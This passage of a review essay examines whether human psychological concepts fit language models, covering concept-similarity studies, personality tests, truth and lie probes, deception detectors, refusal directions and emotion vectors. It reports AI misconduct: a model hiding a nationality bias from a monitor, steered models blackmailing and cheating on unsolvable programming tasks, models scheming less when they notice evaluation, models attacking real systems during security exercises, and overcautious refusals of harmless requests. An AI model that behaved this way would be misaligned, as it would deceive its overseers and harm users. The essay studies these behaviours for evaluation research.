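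The distances between these activations had a correlation of 0.78 with people's similarity ratings for pairs of words, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The distances also predicted 52 percent of people's odd-one-out choices, where the best possible score was about 68 percent because people do not always agree with each other. The largest errors came where people had relied on colour or texture, which is unsurprising for a model that had learned only from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap across about 4,442 concepts.

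The researchers could also predict finer distinctions from the activations, such as how people rate animals for speed. Across 52 combinations of a category and a rated property, the median correlation was 0.82. They add that a model may not use these activations when it writes ordinary text, so the results are stronger evidence that the model holds this information than that it uses it.

### Shared neurons and typical birds

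In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) compared concepts by the neurons that respond to them, a method also called ExpertLens. They collected 400 sentences about a concept such as "cat" and 1,000 about other things. A neuron counted as an expert on cats if its activity alone could separate the two sets well enough. The similarity of two concepts is the number of experts they share divided by the number that either has. If "cat" has 500 experts, "dog" has 600 and they share 300, the similarity is 300/800, or 0.375.

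On 1,000 pairs of words, this measure correlated with human ratings at 0.79 in a model with 12 billion parameters and 0.70 in one with 70 million. Agreement between people was 0.84. Distances between the models' activations for single words never correlated with the ratings above 0.25. Shared vocabulary cannot fully explain the measure's results. Sentences about cats and dogs have many words in common, which might by itself make the same neurons respond to both, but the correlation was not significant at the very start of training, when the sentences were the same and the network had learned almost nothing.

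Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They used classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). An algorithm then grouped the items by their activations in more than 40 models. With each model's best layer, the groups' agreement with the human categories was about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

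They then measured whether the activation for "bird" was closer to the one for "robin" than to the one for "penguin". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. BERT reached 0.38, though it is much smaller than most of the others. Shani and colleagues conclude that models share our broad categories but miss much of the structure within them.

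They also argue that models compress meaning more efficiently than people do. Their score rewards a small number of tight groups, and the groups derived from models score better than the human categories. This comparison favours the models because it measures tightness by distances between the model's own activations. The sorting algorithm chooses groups to make those distances small, so human categories would probably score worse even if people's concepts were just as compact in their own minds.

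### Why the studies disagree

These four studies do not measure the same thing:

| Study | Taken from the model | Human data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | odd-one-out choices | odd-one-out choices | many shared dimensions, some not |
| Xu and colleagues | activations after a description | odd-one-out choices | 52% (guessing 33%, ceiling 68%) |
| Fedzechkina and colleagues | shared expert neurons | similarity of word pairs | up to 0.79 (people 0.84) |
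| Shani and colleagues | closeness to the category's name | typicality ratings | mostly below 0.2 |

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure similarity in the model. Du and colleagues compared two methods on an open model, Qwen2-VL, using 48 objects. Similarities based on its odd-one-out choices correlated at 0.70 with human similarities, while those based on distances between its activations correlated at 0.42. The two sets correlated at 0.38 with each other. For Llama 3.1, a model without vision, both methods gave correlations of about 0.5 with human similarities. A researcher could therefore report strong or weak agreement between Qwen2-VL and people, depending on the method.

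The low typicality scores need the same caution. A model might hold information about typicality in some form other than the closeness between its activations for "robin" and "bird", and the successful predictions of animals' speed show that activations can contain graded information about members of a category. But the model may still lack a single stable arrangement of concepts. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared arrangements of 30 items based on lists of features and on similarity judgements, and found that they were consistent for people but not for the models tested, which are now several generations old.

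The right standard of success also depends on the purpose of the test. Sorting a robin with the birds is much easier than ranking birds as people do, so a model can pass the first test and fail the second. The first test is enough to check whether a model will confuse food with furniture, but a model that stands in for human participants in a survey about birds needs to pass both.

### Passing an exam without the concept

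An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why exams still work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and a teacher can choose questions that expose each one. For example, a student might think the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven. She will then make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so one or two examples will reveal it.

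"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a rule that labels every relevant example valid or invalid. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions such that any person who answers all of them correctly must have the correct interpretation. A model might have an interpretation that no person has, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

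They conclude that a human exam is valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Strictly, it is enough that a model could not pass the exam while misunderstanding the concept. But an examiner who knows only how people misunderstand the concept has no reason to assume even this weaker condition.

To look for such cases, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94 percent of the time. After a correct definition, the models failed 40 percent of the time both at producing an example under set conditions and at editing one. When they had to decide whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27 percent of the time. The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

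A further test needed no human graders. After a model answered an exam question correctly, the researchers had it write related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. They also had it write slightly wrong answers to check that it did not approve everything. The model's grade conflicted with the intended one about 31 percent of the time (0.62 on the doubled scale). Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model that makes the same mistake in answering and grading will approve its own error.

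Some of these failures may be slips. A person can understand what a second cousin is and still lose track of a family tree, and many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but not write one. The researchers give examples they think no person who understood the concept would get wrong, but testing people who had passed the definition test would have been a better comparison. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The argument about validity does not depend on these rates, because it is that researchers need evidence about how a model goes wrong before they interpret its exam score as they would a student's.

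### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a version of this problem whenever they use a test developed for one group of people on another. For example, a questionnaire might measure extraversion partly by asking how often someone meets friends. The answer may be a good indicator of extraversion in a city, but in a remote valley it may depend mostly on the distance to the next house. Two equally extraverted people, one in each place, would then get different scores.

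A test is measurement invariant if this does not happen. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, give the condition as

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

Here $x$ is a set of answers, $w$ is the level of the trait, $v$ is the group, and $F$ describes how likely the answers are. Once the trait level is known, the group should make no further difference to how likely the answers are.

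They tested this with questionnaires for the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion. These contain opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". On a five-point scale, someone who agrees with both by answering 4 gets 4 for extraversion from the first and 6 − 4 = 2 from the second. The difference of 2 measures a bias towards agreeing with anything. Among about a million people, the average bias was close to zero. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's bias was higher than 89 percent of people's, so it was still within the human range.

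A second experiment tested whether models' answers group together as people's do. In people, answers to statements about the same trait tend to rise and fall together, which is the evidence for five separate traits. The researchers had each model complete a questionnaire 100 times, sometimes while playing characters with different interests, but no model's answers formed five clean groups. They conclude that either the models do not have personality as psychologists define it for people or the questionnaire measures something else in them. Either way, a high extraversion score does not mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

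These models are also old, and later ones may well give more consistent answers. Consistent answers alone would not show that the tests measure the same thing in models, since a model could learn to agree with the right statements from the many discussions of personality tests in its training data. In a later paper, *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) extend the objection to tests of intelligence and other abilities and call for new tests designed for AI.

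### Deriving traits from the models' own answers

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces a questionnaire of this kind, with 300 items about things that chatbots do but human questionnaires don't cover, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Contreras gave every item to 25 models 30 times and looked for groups of answers that varied together from model to model. He found five traits, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. They reappeared when he split the data in half, and they did not correspond to the Big Five.

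The questionnaire therefore had the internal consistency that the human ones lacked. Contreras then tested whether its scores predicted behaviour. He collected 2,500 of the models' answers to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five traits. The average correlation between the questionnaire scores and these ratings was 0.09. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with so few models even that could be chance.

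The most telling case is guardedness, which people rated most reliably of the five traits. The models therefore did differ in how cautious they were, but the correlation between people's ratings and the models' own reports was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Borrowed human traits cannot explain this mismatch, as they could in earlier research. Models' self-descriptions are apparently a poor guide to their behaviour whichever traits an evaluator asks about.

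The procedure also relied on human concepts. Contreras chose to ask about behaviours that AI researchers already discuss, and he named the traits. The procedure could not have revealed a distinction that none of the 300 items covered. Deriving traits from samples of behaviour instead of self-reports could reduce this dependence, though a person or another model would still have to decide what to record about each sample.

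An evaluator who checks the questionnaire only against other models' ratings may wrongly conclude that it works. On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people, though the difference was barely significant.

### The category fallacy

In 1977 the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman named a similar mistake in medicine the category fallacy. Researchers commit it when they apply a diagnosis developed in one culture to another where nobody has shown that it makes sense, then treat the resulting cases as proof that the disorder exists there. He later illustrated this by reversing the usual direction. Some men in parts of South Asia have severe anxiety about losing semen. Psychiatrists there could write precise criteria for this condition, translate them into English, train interviewers, and report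 how common it is in the United States. The interviewers might agree on every case, but the figures would mean little because few Americans attach that significance to the symptoms.

The interviewers' agreement shows that they apply the criteria consistently, but not that the criteria pick out the same condition in both places. Contreras's questionnaire had the same gap between consistency and validity. Kleinman objects to researchers mistaking an etic category for an emic one. His objection still allows them to ask what the patients themselves are suffering from.

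*Position: Stop Using Culturally Biased Human Cognitive Benchmarks to Evaluate LLMs* (2026) argues that the standard human data come from narrow, mostly Western groups, although culture affects how people think as well as what they think about. A model trained on text from all over the world should not be expected to match any one of these groups. The paper adds that a model's answers can change with small changes to the prompt, whereas the tests are based on the assumption of a stable mind. It attributes the field's contradictory findings to both problems.

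The criticism applies well to typicality. The ratings that Shani and colleagues used come from studies published in the 1970s, and people who rarely see a robin might choose another bird as typical. A model could score poorly on these ratings but agree closely with people elsewhere. Culture cannot explain why two methods gave such different results for Qwen2-VL, though, since both used the same model and human data. Researchers could measure how much culture matters by collecting ratings from several populations. If a model matched none of them, its low score would be harder to blame on a narrow benchmark.

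### Predicting behaviour without a shared concept

Many people who use these tests just want to know how a model will perform, and a score can predict that even if the model shares no concepts with the people who wrote the test. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this basic point. A model that correctly answers 95 percent of a random sample of exam questions should correctly answer about 95 percent of another sample from the same source, whatever method it uses.

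This reply is sound, and it also guards against judging models by human standards without good reason, a bias Millière (2024) describes in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. A model that reaches correct answers by an unfamiliar route may be competent in its own way. Claude's two-route method of addition differs from the one taught in schools, but someone who needs the sum has no reason to object.

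A prediction based on a test still needs its own evidence, as the questionnaire for chatbots showed, and it covers only cases like those in the test. Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer questions about drug interactions. A pharmacist who has passed a licensing exam can usually answer questions the exam left out, because they have probably understood the principles. The hospital cannot assume this about a model with the same mark. It could test the model on a sample of the questions its staff ask. This would support a prediction without any claim about concepts, but the hospital would have to test again when the questions changed.

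## Applying the checks to truth, deception, harm and emotion

Testing a model on a sample of real questions works when somebody can recognise a wrong answer, but much less well if the model misleads its testers, because a skilful deceiver behaves like an honest model. Developers therefore hope to read truth, deception, harm and emotion from a model's activations. All four are evaluator's categories, and researchers have put each through at least some of the checks that separated "mine" from "black" in Othello.

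### What truth probes respond to

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones on topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated this with a 33-billion-parameter model in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, and their probes were right 69 to 97 percent of the time on new topics.

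They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that had scored 81 to 83 percent on scientific facts scored 37 to 41 percent on negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score on negated facts to between 53 and 60 percent.

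Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. They concluded that models encode truth along two directions, a general one and another that reverses when a statement contains a negation. Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe that gives weight $a$ to the general direction and $b$ to the other then has the score

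$$a\,t + b\,t\,p = t\,(a + b\,p)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, a true affirmative statement scores 3 and a true negated one scores −1, so the probe classifies the negated statement as false. The training data favor the general direction when they include both affirmative and negated statements, but not when every statement is affirmative, because $p$ is then always +1.

Levinstein and Herrmann have a broader objection that better training on negation would not answer. Researchers can only train a probe on statements they can label with confidence, and among those, the true ones are nearly always the ones that are commonly believed, appear in textbooks or are easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts included the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. Researchers can use common misconceptions to separate truth from popular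 belief, but separating truth from what scientists accept is much harder, because researchers rely on scientists for the labels.

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, trains a probe on pairs made of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

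The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.99 to "The earth is not flat" and 0.01 to "The earth is flat" has a loss of 0.0001. But a probe that gives 0.99 to every sentence without "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with it has the same loss, whether or not the sentences are true.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracies that were often above 80 percent, using a step meant to hide the grammatical difference between affirmative and negated sentences. This step failed on Levinstein and Herrmann's sentences. At two of the three layers they tested, the probes gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 or more and negated ones less than 0.04, and accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent. A better way of hiding the negation might fix this, but the loss would still not single out truth, because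 the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also add up to 1.

Even an accurate truth probe need not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare relying on such a probe to forecasting share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good, but the uncle neither believes them nor acts on them. Interventions can test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, and the results are mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that edits to activations could make models treat false statements as true and vice versa. In Gemma-2-2B, Palit and colleagues removed the components that contribute only to a truthfulness probe's score. The score fell from 41.9 to 29.8, and the model's next word changed in 25 percent of cases, whereas the same procedure for toxicity never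 changed the next word. Truth therefore seems more closely tied to the output than toxicity, although the removed components may also have other functions.

### Truth for the assistant and truth for the character

A language model can also answer as a character with false beliefs. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent tests of how this affects truth and lie probes, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models play 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a wizard and a phlogiston chemist like Priestley, and collected 8,916 answers to factual questions.

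They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model is lying when it answers as a chemist who believes in phlogiston. They chose the definition on practical grounds, because the user receives the same false information whatever the model's motive. An evaluator who wanted to know what the character believes would label the chemist's answers as not lies.

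In the first test, true answers followed the ordinary assistant's instructions and false answers followed a character's, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the instructions. In the second test, both kinds of answer followed the character's instructions. In three more tests, truth conflicted with a rival category, such as obedience. For example, the model had to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, so "(13)" was correct but disobedient and "[11]" was wrong but obedient. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

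| What the probe was trained on | Different instructions | Same instructions | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple facts, stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| characters with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| true and false answers to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
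| simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first five probes come from earlier work, one of them adapted. They did well in the first test, but in the obedience test all five tended to rank a wrong answer that followed instructions above a right answer that did not. Klein measured the same nuisance sensitivity in restaurant reviews, where it matters less. A monitor built on such a probe could let a falsehood through because the model had been told to produce it.

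Von Klinski and colleagues propose the probe in the last row. Its training data included correct answers that disobeyed an order, so its perfect score in the obedience test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on characters absent from its training data is better evidence that it tracks the assistant's version of the truth. Other rival categories probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests against rival categories almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both kinds of answer followed the same instructions, and nobody has identified the cause.

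A probe with only two classes, true and false, also has to classify statements that fit neither. One of Levinstein and Herrmann's examples is "France is hexagonal", which is true enough for a schoolchild but not for a surveyor. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) propose a probe with more than two classes, which at least lets an evaluator measure how many statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false.

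### Why examples of deception are hard to find

Deception is not the same as saying something false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. Falsehood, disbelief and the aim to mislead can come apart:

| Case | Statement is false | Speaker thinks it false | Speaker aims to mislead |
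|---|---|---|---|
| an outdated answer in good faith | yes | no | no |
| an actor's line | yes | yes | no |
| a true but misleading answer | no | no | yes |
| a lie told for gain | yes | yes | yes |

The third case occurs in practice. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. A probe that detects only statements the model represents as false would miss this deception.

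To evaluate a detector of strategic deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have such examples, partly because deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum can fool predators by playing dead without considering what they believe, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second model. It was rewarded in training for favouring some nationalities and penalised if a monitor caught it mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The model may have planned to conceal its bias or may just have developed a habit of harsher wording, and the summaries look the same either way.

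Role-play also makes deception hard to judge. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but added stage directions such as "I snap to attention". MASK counts this as dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would probably write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. But the question itself may have led Gemini to notice that the scenario was artificial, so its guess isn't conclusive evidence of what it assumed during the role-play.

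A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped the characters it played in MASK when told to stop role-playing. If Gemini has come to believe that it is Qwen, it is mistaken rather than lying when it says so.

### What published deception probes detect

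Researchers usually avoid these problems by giving the model an instruction. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) compares kinds of audit using the data set Liars' Bench, which labels a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. This rule is clear and excludes simple ignorance. But it establishes only that the model could have answered correctly and was told not to, which is also true of an actor who says something false in a play without lying.

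Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to lie about their beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. The paper also tests four kinds of detector, two of them probes, on lies told in response to prompts. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 models trained to lie, the probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a judge that read the written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected beliefs that show up in such reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

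Probes also have to do better than simply asking the model. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82, while their best method reached 0.88. They had trained some of these models to lie but not to defend their lies consistently, so asking may work less well on a model that does defend its lies.

The published probes therefore detect lying on instruction, often well, though sometimes they detect the instruction instead of the lie. They may still work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues do not deny this, but argue that nobody can check without reliable examples. Even with such examples, a probe could generalise only if different deceptions had something in common inside the model.

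### Lessons from teaching apes to sign

In the 1970s several teams tried to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", some observers thought she had invented a compound word, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who led a similar project with a chimpanzee named Nim, reviewed the video recordings and found that Nim's signs mostly followed prompts from his teachers.

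*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, has the same weaknesses as earlier research on ape language. The ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. A transcript in which a model writes that it must hide its plan is as striking as the report that the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and needs the same caution. An evaluator could count how often this happens and rerun the scenario without the reason to deceive. If the model makes the same false statement just as often, the supposed motive does not explain it.

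Inferring motives may be even harder with models than with apes. Smith and colleagues point out that anyone who knows two of three things about an agent (what it believes, what it wants and what it does) can make a reasonable guess at the third. People who study animals can usually assume that the animal wants food or safety. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are in doubt, and in a conversation the model's only actions are the words it produces.

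### Separating harm from refusal

An evaluator could use "harm" to mean offensive text, a request whose answer might hurt someone, or a request that the model declines. A harassment report that quotes an abusive message contains offensive text but does no harm. An overcautious model might refuse to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", which is a harmless question about stopping a computer program.

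In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal. Deleting it made models refuse far less, and adding it made them refuse more. Since most requests that models refuse are harmful, this direction could be taken for the model's concept of harm.

Jiachen Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) by studying harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations just before the reply, after the fixed text that marks the end of the user's turn. Activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those just before the reply grouped mainly by whether the model refused.

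They then steered the models along each direction. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to judge harmless requests as harmful. Adding the refusal direction made them refuse, generally without changing that judgement. Some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place. A model that complies with a dangerous request may therefore still represent it as harmful, and an evaluator who measures only refusals would miss this.

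This is some of the best evidence for any safety category, because the cases of disagreement and the interventions support the same division. It does not show where models draw the line between harmful and harmless. People chose which requests to count as harmful, and a direction for "illegal" or "the kind of thing developers object to" would fit most of them. Requests that are legal but harmful, such as asking for help persuading a friend to stop taking a necessary medicine, would be a better test.

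### Character traits and emotions

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Given a trait's name, such as "evil", and a short description, a language model writes instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that discourage it, and questions that might bring it out. The persona vector is the average activation over answers that show the trait minus the average over answers that do not. The researchers focused on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up.

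Adding a vector to the activations made the trait stronger in the model's answers. When the researchers trained models further on flawed data, the shift along a trait's vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model then showed that trait. Shifts along the vectors for other traits gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86. A trait's own vector was therefore the better predictor, but the traits overlapped considerably.

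Because the contrast comes from opposing instructions, an "evil" vector might partly encode that the model was told to be evil. The same confusion undermined several lie probes. The training experiment reduces this concern somewhat, since those models changed without being told to be evil.

Emotion needs an even more careful definition, because a model could represent a character's envy, the user's envy or an emotion of its own assistant character. None of these representations would establish that the model feels anything. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes for envy as well as ambition, but the envy probes detect envy in a passage about people.

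Anthropic's 2026 paper *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* examines what underlies models' apparent emotions. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters experience one of 171 emotions, and computed a direction for each emotion from the activations on those stories. The directions responded to the same emotions in other kinds of text. Steering towards "desperate" made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve honestly, and steering towards "calm" made both less likely. In some cases the model cheated more without using any emotional language, so a reader of its output would have missed the change.

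The directions therefore meet the standard for use. But they mostly track the emotion relevant to the text at that moment, which may belong to a character in a story, and not a lasting mood. Anthropic describes the results as "functional emotions" and does not claim that the model experiences them. "Desperate" also may not be the right name for its direction. People in desperate stories are usually short of time and options, so the direction could stand for "no acceptable way out". Stories about someone who calmly accepts a hopeless situation would help to separate desperation from having no way out.

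### Do human psychological terms fit an assistant?

In "The Persona Selection Model" (2026), Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah gave a general reason to expect such terms to work. On their account, a language model first learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Since people wrote most of that text, an evaluator can describe the Assistant's beliefs, goals and dispositions in roughly human terms. Their account would explain why training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. If the training makes a malicious character more likely, the model should also show that character's other habits.

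Pierucci and colleagues object that a term can describe behaviour well without naming its internal cause. Researchers have fitted utility functions to models' choices and found the choices fairly coherent, but these functions do not show what produced the choices. A model may also respond to a change in incentives without representing anything like profit or self-interest. Behaviour that looks like self-preservation might depend on a combination of oversight, available tools and task progress that people have no word for.

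The two positions are less opposed than they look. Marks and his co-authors leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's agency, and they discuss the possibility that the underlying network has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. Pierucci and colleagues accept that familiar terms are indispensable for evaluation, and they have no confirmed example of a cause without a human name. The studies of traits and emotions favour trying human terms first, because directions with human names had roughly the effects their names suggest. But those studies started from human names, so they provide little evidence about what else might be driving behaviour. Contreras found that the traits that distinguished chatbots did not correspond to the Big Five, which is a reason to be wary of borrowing the details of human psychology.

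An evaluator could test how well a human term fits a direction inside a model by using the term to predict the side effects of steering along that direction. A desperate person tends to be hasty and to take risks. If steering towards "desperate" has those effects, the term helps predict the model's behaviour. If steering also has effects that nobody would expect of a desperate person, and they recur in new settings, the term covers only part of what the direction does.

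### Internal readouts in safety assessments

Developers have begun to use such readings in system cards, which describe a new model and its tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes cases in training where the model worked out one answer to a problem but kept writing another, and expressed distress about it in its reasoning. In some of these cases, sparse autoencoder features that researchers had linked to panic and frustration were active. The card treats this activity as suggestive of internal representations of emotion. That claim is suitably modest, because the reasoning itself contained distressed language, and a feature that responds to such language in any text would also have been active. A simple control would be to give the model the same words as a quotation from someone else.

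Readings of whether a model recognises a test could matter more, because they affect how far every other result can be trusted. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study of scheming in which models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned that they were being evaluated, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. An internal measure would help, but Noël found that the directions for distinguishing tests from non-tests change greatly with the wording of the prompts used to define them.

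Anthropic also used internal readings to investigate incidents in 2026 in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence otherwise. Making the truth more obvious did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic revised its first interpretation and warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone. The internal readings gave weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

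Friedman and Duede's distinction between belief and acceptance applies to Mythos 5, which may have believed that its targets were simulated or may have adopted that assumption because the task required it. A probe for "simulation" could score highly in both cases. An investigator could try to distinguish them by first changing the evidence that the targets were real, then changing what the model stood to gain by continuing, and seeing which change affected the score.
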